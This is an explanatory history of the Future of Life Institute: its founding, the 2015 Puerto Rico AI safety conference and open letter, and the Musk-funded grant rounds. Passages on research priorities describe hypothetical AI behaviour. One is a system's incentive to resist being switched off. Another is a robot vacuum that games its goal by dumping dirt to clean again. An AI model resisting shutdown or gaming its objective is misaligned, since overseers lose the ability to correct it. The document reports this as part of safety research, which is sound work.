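# The Future of Life Institute, from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference to the 2023 pause letter

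## What is the Future of Life Institute, and who founded it?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It has worked mostly on artificial intelligence (AI), but also on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Five people founded it in the Boston area in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the programmer and philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, and two graduate students, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. At first it had no paid staff. Over the next nine years it held conferences, funded research, made films, started an annual award and began lobbying. In 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and the letter made news around the world.

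### The ideas behind it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Even a war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe in this sense if the survivors could rebuild.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone to popularise the term "existential risk". In *Human Extinction*, an interview with the Atlantic, Bostrom (2012) argued that if future generations matter in proportion to their numbers, then reducing existential risk does more good than almost anything else a person could do. The people who might live in the future vastly outnumber those alive now, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction counts for a great many lives. Someone who thinks we owe little to people who may never exist can reject this conclusion, but would still have an ordinary reason to care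 about a disaster that could happen in their own lifetime. Bostrom also thought it unlikely that any natural hazard would wipe out humanity within a century. He expected the biggest risks to come from technologies that nobody had built yet, such as machine intelligence and molecular nanotechnology. This helps explain why an organisation worried about extinction sought out computer scientists and biologists rather than working on asteroids.

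Two more terms describe the kind of AI that worried the founders. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all such tasks. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, a report on a letter that FLI organised in 2025, quotes the letter's description of systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The fear is that people might build such a system, give it a goal that does not quite match what they want, and then be unable to correct it.

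AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend and avoid serious harm. The *Our people* page of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) includes economics and law in this work, along with technical research on verification, validity, security and control. According to the page, the founders want the research to begin well before its results are needed because it may take decades. In May 2026, three years after FLI asked the industry to pause, the page still included the statement that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology".

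### The setting in 2014

In 2014 these were minority concerns, but they were becoming more common. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists three events for the year: the founding of FLI, the launch of AI Impacts (a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do), and the publication of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the book, which came out that summer, shortly after FLI's launch, Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have goals unrelated to human welfare, and that its makers might get only one chance to set those goals correctly.

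The Independent, a British daily, had already printed a shorter statement of the worry on 1 May 2014, in an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Tegmark, and Frank Wilczek, who had won a Nobel Prize in physics. They argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that it would be a mistake to dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction. They complained that hardly anyone studied the problem seriously outside a few small non-profits. They named FLI as one of those non-profits, but the endorsement was not fully independent, since Hawking, Russell and Wilczek all sat on FLI's advisory board.

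The other three institutes on the list were older:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, began in 2000 under another name and worked on the mathematics of keeping a very capable AI system under control.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom set up at Oxford in 2005, studied existential risk in general until it closed in 2024.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, was barely running when FLI appeared. Tallinn was one of its founders too.

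FLI had seed money from Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, but otherwise relied on people working in their spare time. FHI, by contrast, had a rich benefactor from the beginning. *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, in a chapter called *The Misfit Prodigy*, retells FHI's lore about a university dinner where Bostrom talked earnestly about existential risk to a donor named Martin, who was planning to fund future-minded research at Oxford. The details are hazy after two decades, and Bostrom recalls no single turning point.

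The founders thought the field lacked outreach. MIRI had decided to concentrate on technical research and leave public persuasion to others, while FHI and CSER were primarily research centres. None of the three was on the American East Coast, where FLI would have easy access to Harvard and MIT. FLI would bring together people who already cared about existential risk and take their concerns to working scientists, especially AI researchers, most of whom did not yet regard safety as part of their job.

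Within weeks, sympathetic readers objected that a fourth organisation with such close ties to the other three might only spread their conclusions and never question them. FLI considered the other three its sister organisations. In a case study for the REF, the British government's assessment of university research, Cambridge later listed FLI among the bodies that CSER had influenced. Universities write such case studies to show their impact, so the claim should be discounted somewhat, but some influence is hard to doubt because Tallinn was involved in both organisations.

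### The five founders

Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, was the driving force behind FLI. The Berggruen Institute's *Max Tegmark* profile credits him with a part in the galaxy-clustering work that shared first prize in the journal *Science*'s "Breakthrough of the Year" for 2003. While touring to promote his popular book *Our Mathematical Universe*, he visited MIRI and asked how he could help. He was very good at recruiting famous people, and FLI's scientific advisory board soon included the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman, who both had experience explaining science to the public and some prior connection with Tegmark. An older encyclopaedia entry, *Future of Life Institute*, counted thirteen men and one woman on the board in 2017.

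Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had already founded the Foundational Questions Institute with Tegmark. It pays for research into basic problems in physics that ordinary funders tend to avoid, so the two knew how to run a grants competition before FLI had any money to give away. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre* page, he also co-created Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts about science and technology.

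Tallinn brought money and connections. He was a founding engineer of Skype, the internet telephone service, and had become a regular donor to organisations that work on existential risk.

Krakovna was a graduate student at Harvard and a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. She did much of the early organising and later became a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. FLI then had a founder working in the industry it hoped to persuade. Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, was a graduate student at Boston University. Her writing for a general audience included five articles on AI for the Huffington Post in 2015.

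### The launch and the volunteer years

FLI launched publicly on 24 May 2014 at MIT, where Alda moderated a panel discussion called "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists a subject for each of the five speakers. The Harvard geneticists George Church and Ting Wu covered synthetic biology and personal genetics, respectively, and the economist Andrew McAfee covered the effects of automation on wealth and inequality. The other two speakers covered AI. Wilczek spoke about near-term AI and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Tallinn spoke about long-term AI, including superintelligence and the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow.

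The mission statement was just as broad. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quotes it in full. The statement includes the phrase "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future" and does not mention AI.

Accounts of FLI disagree about the month it was founded. The encyclopaedia entry that counted the advisory board gives March 2014 but doesn't link the date to an event. FLI's *Our history* page gives May 2014 and ties the founding to the launch at MIT. FLI must have existed in some form before the launch, because the Independent article named it on 1 May and the Future of Humanity Institute advertised the MIT event in advance. March is most likely when the five founders began to organise, and May when they went public.

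The volunteers planned their work at brainstorming meetings. Local scientists and nearby advisory board members attended, as did members of the rationalist community, a loose, largely online circle with a long-standing interest in AI risk. They discussed possible projects in the full group, then split into smaller groups to carry them out. Anybody could send suggestions to an "idea bank", though FLI expected to get to only a fraction of them. The first projects included improving Wikipedia articles on existential risk and a plan to gather AI researchers to work out safety guidelines. That plan led to the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, where Elon Musk gave FLI its first large donation.

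In 2015, its first full calendar year, FLI still worked on risks other than AI. FLI's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), describes an April meeting with Church and other biologists on the risks of biotechnology. The participants saw opportunities for FLI in the field, and FLI endorsed a statement by a group of scientists about the creation of potential pandemic pathogens. Towards the end of the year, FLI also began working on nuclear weapons and supported research into which companies and institutions invest in their production.

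### Four kinds of work

Since then, FLI has done roughly four kinds of work. It brings people together, mostly at invitation-only conferences where AI researchers meet economists, lawyers and philosophers. It gives grants for outside research. It campaigns in public through open letters, short films, a podcast and an annual award. It also lobbies legislators, officials and diplomats.

One kind of activity often led to another. The Puerto Rico conference produced an open letter, and Musk's gift at the end of it funded the first grants programme. Lobbying developed more slowly than the rest. In September 2015 FLI and CSER held a discussion of AI safety in London for an audience that included British MPs, and the next month Tegmark and Bostrom spoke at a United Nations event. By 2020 FLI was writing to the European Commission about the content of a planned law, in a letter with more than 120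 signatures, and in March 2022 Tegmark testified in the European Parliament.

EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, a short profile, reports that the institute received about 1,500 donations between its founding and December 2022. It also lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 was much larger than these sums.

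The table gives the main events up to March 2023. Most of the dates are FLI's own.

| Date | Event | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Public launch at MIT | Convening |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter on AI research | Convening |
| July 2015 | First AI safety grants, $7 million to 37 teams | Grants |
| July 2015 | Open letter against offensive autonomous weapons | Campaigning |
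| January 2017 | Asilomar conference in California, which led to the Asilomar AI Principles | Convening |
| July 2017 | States adopt a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons; FLI had rallied 3,700 scientists behind it | Campaigning, lobbying |
| October 2017 | First Future of Life Award, to the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov | Campaigning |
| November 2017 | *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons | Campaigning |
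| 2018 | Second grants programme, on AGI | Grants |
| Mid-2018 | Pledge against lethal autonomous weapons | Campaigning |
| Early 2019 | Second Puerto Rico conference, on AGI | Convening |
| June 2020 | Open letter to the European Commission on AI regulation | Lobbying |
| 2021 | Cryptocurrency gift; new $25 million grants programme on existential risk | Grants |
| March 2022 | Tegmark testifies in the European Parliament | Lobbying |
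| March 2023 | Open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI training runs | Campaigning |

### Who runs it now

Sources differ on who is president of FLI because the title has passed from Tegmark to Aguirre. FLI's history page still calls Tegmark president in its entries for 2024, and some reference works still name him as president. In May 2026, the staff page listed Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as founder and chair of the board. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*, a report on events of September 2026, gives Aguirre the same title. The other three founders remain on the board, with Chita-Tegmark as its secretary.

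The staff page lists 38 people, counting Aguirre, and 20 of them work on policy. They include a litigation strategist, a UN engagement lead, a representative in Korea and someone who builds coalitions with labour unions. A standing notice on FLI's website calls it "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank". Whether it is the oldest depends on what counts as a think tank, since MIRI is fourteen years older.

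## What happened at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference?

FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Tallinn, CSER and FLI provided the money and the organisers. They wanted people who build AI to talk with economists, lawyers and ethicists, and to agree on research that would help the technology turn out well. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay for the website Edge, Tegmark (2015) wrote that the most interesting question about AI is what we do about it, rather than what we think about it. Guests could work on that question together even if they disagreed about superintelligence.

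### The guests and the rules

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) puts attendance at roughly 70 researchers. The group photograph's caption on the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) page lists 79 people, but some are investors and FLI volunteers.

The industry guests came mostly from Google. DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, attended and sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee. Google had bought DeepMind a year earlier. Ilya Sutskever, then a Google researcher, also attended, and co-founded OpenAI later that year. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also include Google's general counsel and the two founders of Vicarious, an AI start-up.

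The academics included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Thomas Dietterich was president of AAAI, the field's leading scientific society, and Francesca Rossi was president of IJCAI, which runs one of its main conferences. The existing safety groups, whose members were unfamiliar company for some of the academics, sent Bostrom and several colleagues from FHI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares from MIRI, and the philosopher Huw Price from CSER.

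FLI invited no journalists. It applied the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, and also promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. The organisers had been planning the event for at least six months. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, notes that they did not make it public until it was over. In mid-January they still refused to give Popular Science a complete guest list. They later published biographies and most of the slides.

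### Three days of talks

The programme had four themes: the economy, the law, the route to human-level AI, and what might happen after that. Saturday morning began with one overview talk on each. Each theme then had a three-hour session, usually a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel. The organisers left the early afternoons free for the beach and small discussion groups.

The first full session, on Saturday afternoon, was about jobs and wages. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Dileep George of Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University discussed how and when someone might build human-level AI. The organisers asked people to wait until the afternoon to discuss what such machines would do and whether they would have goals.

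That session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is runaway self-improvement by machines, which Tallinn had spoken about at FLI's launch. The speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who doubted that an intelligence explosion was close. Yudkowsky and Legg sat on the panel with Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who had popularised the idea of the singularity.

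The conference spent Monday morning on law and ethics, including who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. The programme illustrated the difficulty with a joke that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers would get 16,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes.

### The open letter

A participant confirmed on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) that an open letter circulated at the conference. The Future of Life Institute published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, about a week later. It is short and mild. Its signatories state that AI research is making steady progress, that its effect on society will probably grow, and that the benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They therefore recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial",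 by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

The letter comes closest to a warning in a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls", which it does not define. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it gives no date for human-level AI. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down.

More than 8,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known researchers in deep learning (the method behind most recent progress in AI). Hawking, Musk, most of MIRI's staff and the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia also signed.

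Some signatories dismissed talk of doom. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", according to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), Bengio worried that "crazy people" who believed in extreme danger might target researchers like him, and George thought researchers had a duty to explain the difference between Hollywood and reality.

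All of this was consistent with signing, because a signatory had to accept only that AI was becoming more important and that somebody should study how to make it behave as intended. An engineer worried about self-driving cars could agree to that as easily as Yudkowsky could.

The signatures are hard to interpret, however. GiveWell, the American charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, sent people to the conference. Its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) admits that GiveWell's staff did not know whether the signatories thought loss of control over advanced AI was worth researching. The staff argued that it hardly mattered. If the signatories did think so, that was a reason to take the risk seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, then the people best placed to examine the risk were neglecting it, which was also a reason for concern.

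This overlooks signatories who had thought about the risk and judged it small. One of them, Selman, had told Popular Science in January that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us".

### The research priorities

The letter came with a longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) gave examples of the work they had in mind. (Daniel Dewey was a researcher at FHI.) Hassabis, Dietterich and many other attendees commented on drafts, and AI Magazine published the document in December. The short-term half covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science, and divides the computer science into verification, validity, security and control.

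Verification means proving that a system has certain formally stated properties, or asking "Did I build the system right?" The paper's example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers checked its code mathematically against a specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes. AI is harder to verify. Ordinary software runs on a known machine, but a robot operates in surroundings that its designers only partly know, and a program that learns will change after they finish it.

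A system can pass such a test and still behave badly. Validity means that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour ("Did I build the right system?"). Russell and colleagues write that a typical verification theorem shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified system can still fail if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong thing to require.

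Their example of a wrong ψ is telling a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. This meets the requirement perfectly, but the owner wanted a clean floor. No proof can rule out this sort of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

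Security means preventing outsiders from deliberately manipulating the system. In 2014 the Heartbleed bug, a flaw in widely used encryption software, let attackers read private data from the memory of web servers. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites SAFE, a project of the American military research agency DARPA, which built memory protection into both hardware and software and might make such flaws much rarer.

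Control is people's ability to direct or correct a system that is already running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" A practical example is an automated car that has to hand the driving back to a person.

The long-term half of the document applies the same four headings to AI that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks:

- **Verification** becomes the problem of checking a system that rewrites itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem gets in the way here, since a powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly vouch for another one like itself.
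- **Validity** includes whether a machine that has learned a human concept will still apply it sensibly in radically new circumstances.
- **Security** extends to "containers" for AI systems that might do harm outside them.
- **Control** has to deal with a system's reasons to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish its task once it is off. The authors call a system that lacks this tendency "corrigible".

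MIRI and FHI had been working on problems like these for years. Soares later wrote that MIRI compiled its technical agenda to prepare for the conference, and the priorities document cites that agenda extensively. The document's four headings cover both this work and ordinary engineering problems. A superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal would fail in the same way as the vacuum cleaner, with far worse results, so a computer scientist could see how the two problems were related without accepting Bostrom's forecasts.

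Russell and colleagues also argued that a modest investment in safety makes sense even if superintelligence is very unlikely, as long as the probability isn't negligible, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They used Ernest Rutherford as an example of why experts shouldn't be certain that human-level AI will never arrive. Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

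The argument works for modest sums, but the comparison with insurance is loose. An insurer pays out after any fire the policy covers, while early research helps only if it applies to the machines people eventually build. The paper also acknowledges colleagues' doubts, quoting a 2008–09 AAAI panel that recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still recommended more research.

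### How the press told it

News coverage made the letter sound more alarming than it was. Popular Science singled out CNET and BBC News for presenting it as a move to protect humanity from machines and rein in AI research. Neither story included a comment from anyone who had helped write the letter. Krakovna was alarmed that journalists had focused on superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. Selman said the letter was partly meant to calm this hysteria, and that he worried more about problems such as a mortgage lender's software breaking privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data.

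Soon after the Popular Science article appeared, Musk announced that he would give $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, with FLI awarding the grants. He also spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine then added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

So the reporters had misread the letter but were not entirely wrong about the organisation. FLI had given Musk a place in the session on the intelligence explosion, and a celebrity's fears were always likely to get more attention than a paragraph on formal verification. McMillan's (2015) report for Wired, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds*, opened with Musk walking on stage in Puerto Rico and only then turned to more immediate problems. FLI does not seem to have minded the coverage much. In *January 2015 Newsletter*, Galef (2015)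 proudly listed fifteen outlets that had featured the letter, including CNET and the BBC.

### Did it make AI safety respectable?

In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Soares called the conference the turning point. He had arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, and instead found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He expected that some people would one day regard Puerto Rico as the birthplace of AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. But he was writing to MIRI's supporters the day before a fundraiser. Selman was also in San Juan that weekend, and he left believing that runaway AI was a subject for "a few people". The two men had different research in mind, so both could honestly report agreement that more research was needed.

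Interest in AI risk was also growing for other reasons. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller, and Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were repeating its warning. Deep learning was producing impressive results, and the big technology companies were hiring its experts. MIRI had noticed growing interest during 2014, before the conference, and *2015 in review* (Malo 2016) credited the further growth in 2015 to both the conference and the response to Bostrom's book. Timelines Wiki adds the film *Ex Machina* and a popular series on the blog Wait But Why. Even earlier, senior computer scientists had been willing to discuss the subject on the AAAI panel that Selman co-chaired.

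Soares mentioned AAAI's first workshop on safety and ethics as a sign that the field was taking notice, but it took place in the same month as the conference, so AAAI must have planned it beforehand. The AI safety sessions that two other leading conferences, IJCAI and NIPS, scheduled for later in 2015 are better evidence, as is Russell and Selman's decision to become research advisers to MIRI, a group that most academics had ignored.

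The conference's influence on GiveWell may have mattered most in the long run. GiveWell's staff had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists paid so little attention to the risk from AI, and they paused this work when they heard about the conference. By August, after attending it and reviewing the counter-arguments, they found them largely unconvincing. Open Philanthropy made AI safety one of its main causes in 2016. GiveWell had been interested for years, so the conference probably sped up this decision more than it caused it.

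Researchers still disagreed about the danger after safety work became respectable. In November 2015, ten months after the conference, Khatchadourian reported that many prominent AI researchers thought Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction. By then, though, a computer scientist applying for a safety grant could point to the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI among those who had called for the work.

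## What did Elon Musk's 10 million dollars pay for?

About $8 million of Musk's gift paid for two rounds of research grants, 37 in 2015 and ten in 2018. Before 2015, university researchers who wanted to study AI safety had few places to apply for money. Open Philanthropy, which contributed to the first round, regarded it as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject.

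### The gift and its terms

FLI announced the gift on 15 January 2015, ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended. Siegel's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted the announcement, in which Musk said he agreed with the researchers who had signed the open letter. CSER (2015) added that people anywhere in the world could apply and that most of the money would go to technical research, with the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. The Christian Science Monitor gave its article a more dramatic headline, *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), but explained that FLI wasn't trying to halt AI research.

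FLI chose the projects and checked on their progress, but the money went through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose holder recommends grants from money that has already been irrevocably donated. The fund dealt with the universities' grants offices.

### From 300 applicants to 37 grants

*Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016) dates the call for proposals to 22 January, a week after the announcement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), projects had to make AI "more robust and/or beneficial", and work that only made AI more capable did not qualify. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more powerful. It also wanted projects that ordinary funders would turn down, and warned that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding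 from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic research.

FLI offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project lasting up to three years, and up to $1.5 million for a new centre on AI policy. Universities could keep no more than 15% of a grant for overhead (buildings and administration).

Applicants sent a short summary, a rough budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel screened these and invited the best applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel met in late June to rank them and adjust the budgets. FLI announced the winners on 1 July, and the grants began in September.

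According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, there were nearly 300 applicants, so about one in eight succeeded. The applicants had asked for $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), which lists every award. Thirty-two research projects received about $4.8 million in total. Bostrom's policy centre, a joint venture between Oxford and Cambridge, received $1.5 million, and four grants for workshops and training made up the remaining $450,000.

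The three largest grants went to Bostrom, Russell and Rossi, who all sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. That looks bad, although in such a small field it would have been hard to find strong applicants with no ties to FLI. Open Philanthropy read all the proposals and the panel's written reports, and judged that the panel had consistently chosen on quality, without unduly favouring either established academics or the existing safety groups. Some applicants, however, worried about who was on the panel.

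FLI put the total at $7.1 million, but the grants on its list add up to about $6.7 million, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page now gives $6.5 million. Some projects may have received less than FLI first recommended, but FLI does not explain why the figures differ.

### Why short projects were hard to fund

Only $6 million of Musk's gift was available for the 2015 round, and FLI had to spend $2 million of it in each of three years. Most applicants wanted roughly the same amount each year, and all the projects were due to start at about the same time, so a one-year project would use up part of the first year's $2 million and leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two years.

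Suppose the panel had given three-year projects $1.4 million a year and spent the other $600,000 of the first year's money on one-year projects:

| Millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's money available | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Three-year projects | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| One-year projects | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Unspent | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

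A one-year project would have left two dollars unspent for every dollar it used, and a two-year project would have left one dollar unspent for every two. The panel could spend the full $6 million only by refusing all one- and two-year projects, however good they were.

Open Philanthropy's money did not have this restriction. In the example above, it could have paid the $600,000 for the one-year projects, so that three-year projects could use all of Musk's $2 million each year. Its staff also asked some applicants to spread a one- or two-year budget over a longer period, and many agreed. FLI's 2015 spending is consistent with this. It spent $2.9 million, about 89% of it (roughly $2.6 million) on these grants. That was about $600,000 more than Musk's terms allowed for one year, and Open Philanthropy presumably covered most of the difference.

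Open Philanthropy also thought $6 million was too little for the number of good proposals. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After attending the panel's meeting in June, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in the strongest group. By then it had concluded that nobody was likely to raise the $6 million limit.

### What some of the researchers did

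Russell's project at Berkeley received $342,727, the largest grant after the one to Bostrom's centre. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, describes the project's aim as giving AI systems the human ability to work out what other people want by watching them. This is a way round the problem of the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt so that it can clean it up again, because a machine might learn the right goal from people's behaviour even if nobody can write it down. In 2016 Russell and three colleagues published a paper on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", which treats this learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both score points for getting the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is at the start. This gives the robot a reason to watch her closely and gives her a reason to act in ways that teach it.

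Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on a weakness in this approach. Programs that infer preferences from behaviour usually assume that people choose the best way to get what they want, but people procrastinate, give in to temptation and make mistakes. In a paper presented in 2016, Evans and two colleagues used the example of someone who sets out for a vegetarian café and is tempted into a doughnut shop on the way. A program that assumed perfect planning would infer that he had wanted doughnuts all along. Their program allowed for temptation and false beliefs when inferring his preferences.

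Paul Christiano at Berkeley received only $50,000. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes his project summary. Having a person approve everything a machine does is safe but slow, while letting the machine pursue a fixed goal is fast but dangerous. He proposed that the machine do whatever its operator would have done if she had been involved. The machine would have to predict her choices correctly, and she would need some way to judge tasks too complicated for her to follow alone. Christiano published his ideas mostly in blog posts, and they reappeared in FLI's 2018 grant round.

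Benja Fallenstein's project at MIRI, which received $250,000, was the most theoretical of these. Fallenstein planned to build toy models of an AI system that would not resist its programmers' attempts to correct it, and to find mathematical foundations for reasoning about such systems. The proposal compared this with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on the rocket equation in 1903, long before spaceflight. The comparison is flattering, since Tsiolkovsky knew the physics of rockets, while nobody in 2015 knew how an advanced AI system would work. In a 2016 paper, Fallenstein, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor worked on one of the problems, how an agent can learn to predict other agents that are also predicting it.

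Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to study what "meaningful human control" of a weapon would require. In 2016 she and Richard Moyes, of the British campaign group Article 36, published a briefing paper on the question for diplomats meeting in Geneva.

It is hard to tell how much of this work the grants made possible. Russell's group had several other funders, and MIRI had been studying the problems Fallenstein worked on for years.

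One of the smallest grants, $49,310, went to Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. In 2016 she led a survey of machine-learning researchers that became one of the most cited sources on when they expect human-level AI and how dangerous they think it might be.

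### Open Philanthropy's complaints

Open Philanthropy was happy with the round overall and praised the quality of the proposals, the strength of the panel and how quickly FLI had organised everything. Its review is unusually frank about the problems for one that FLI's staff read before publication.

One problem was that FLI wanted Open Philanthropy's money as well as its advice, which gave it a reason not to dwell on weak proposals. After the first stage, FLI polled its reviewers and passed on an estimate of how many proposals were high-quality. Open Philanthropy's staff then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect. They also thought FLI had failed to draw their attention to certain other issues. They admitted that they had themselves misunderstood when FLI would announce their grant.

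Some applicants also complained that they couldn't tell which research was eligible, and others that they didn't know whether they should negotiate the 15% overhead limit with their universities. The schedule was tight, and FLI was still run by volunteers.

The advice about budgets probably did more harm. FLI had advertised project grants of about $100,000 or more, but after the first stage it told the finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The expert reviewers had suggested this, and it let FLI support more teams. But it also meant that a professor might write a 15-page proposal for less money than it takes to employ a graduate student. Ten of the 32 project grants were below the advertised minimum, and one was for $20,000. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing over this, although none of them did.

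Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets were part of the reason, and that this might help explain why so few of the winning projects involved deep learning, but it never got to ask the applicants. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. That project was a $121,642 study at Georgia Tech of how to tell when a network is about to make a mistake. The shortage of deep learning projects mattered because deep learning was already producing the field's most impressive results in 2015, and nearly all of today's most capable systems depend on it. Still, Russell's and Christiano's questions about what goals a machine should have apply to deep networks as much as to any other kind of AI.

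### The other $4 million

FLI had said in 2015 that it would spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift on whichever areas proved most promising. It opened a second competition in 2018, focused on AGI. Open Philanthropy had given FLI another $100,000, mainly to run a further call for proposals.

The 2018 competition was harder to win, with about one applicant in 18 succeeding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams requested $47 million. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten winners, whose grants ranged from $78,289 to $276,000.

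One of the two largest grants went to Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, who planned to study how governments and companies might manage advanced AI, including whether they could verify that others were keeping an agreement about it. The other went to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University, who had spent years on a mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent and wanted to extend it to the problem of keeping such an agent under control. Other recipients studied how to discourage companies from cutting corners on safety in a race to build AGI, and how robots could learn the preferences of people who disagree with one another.

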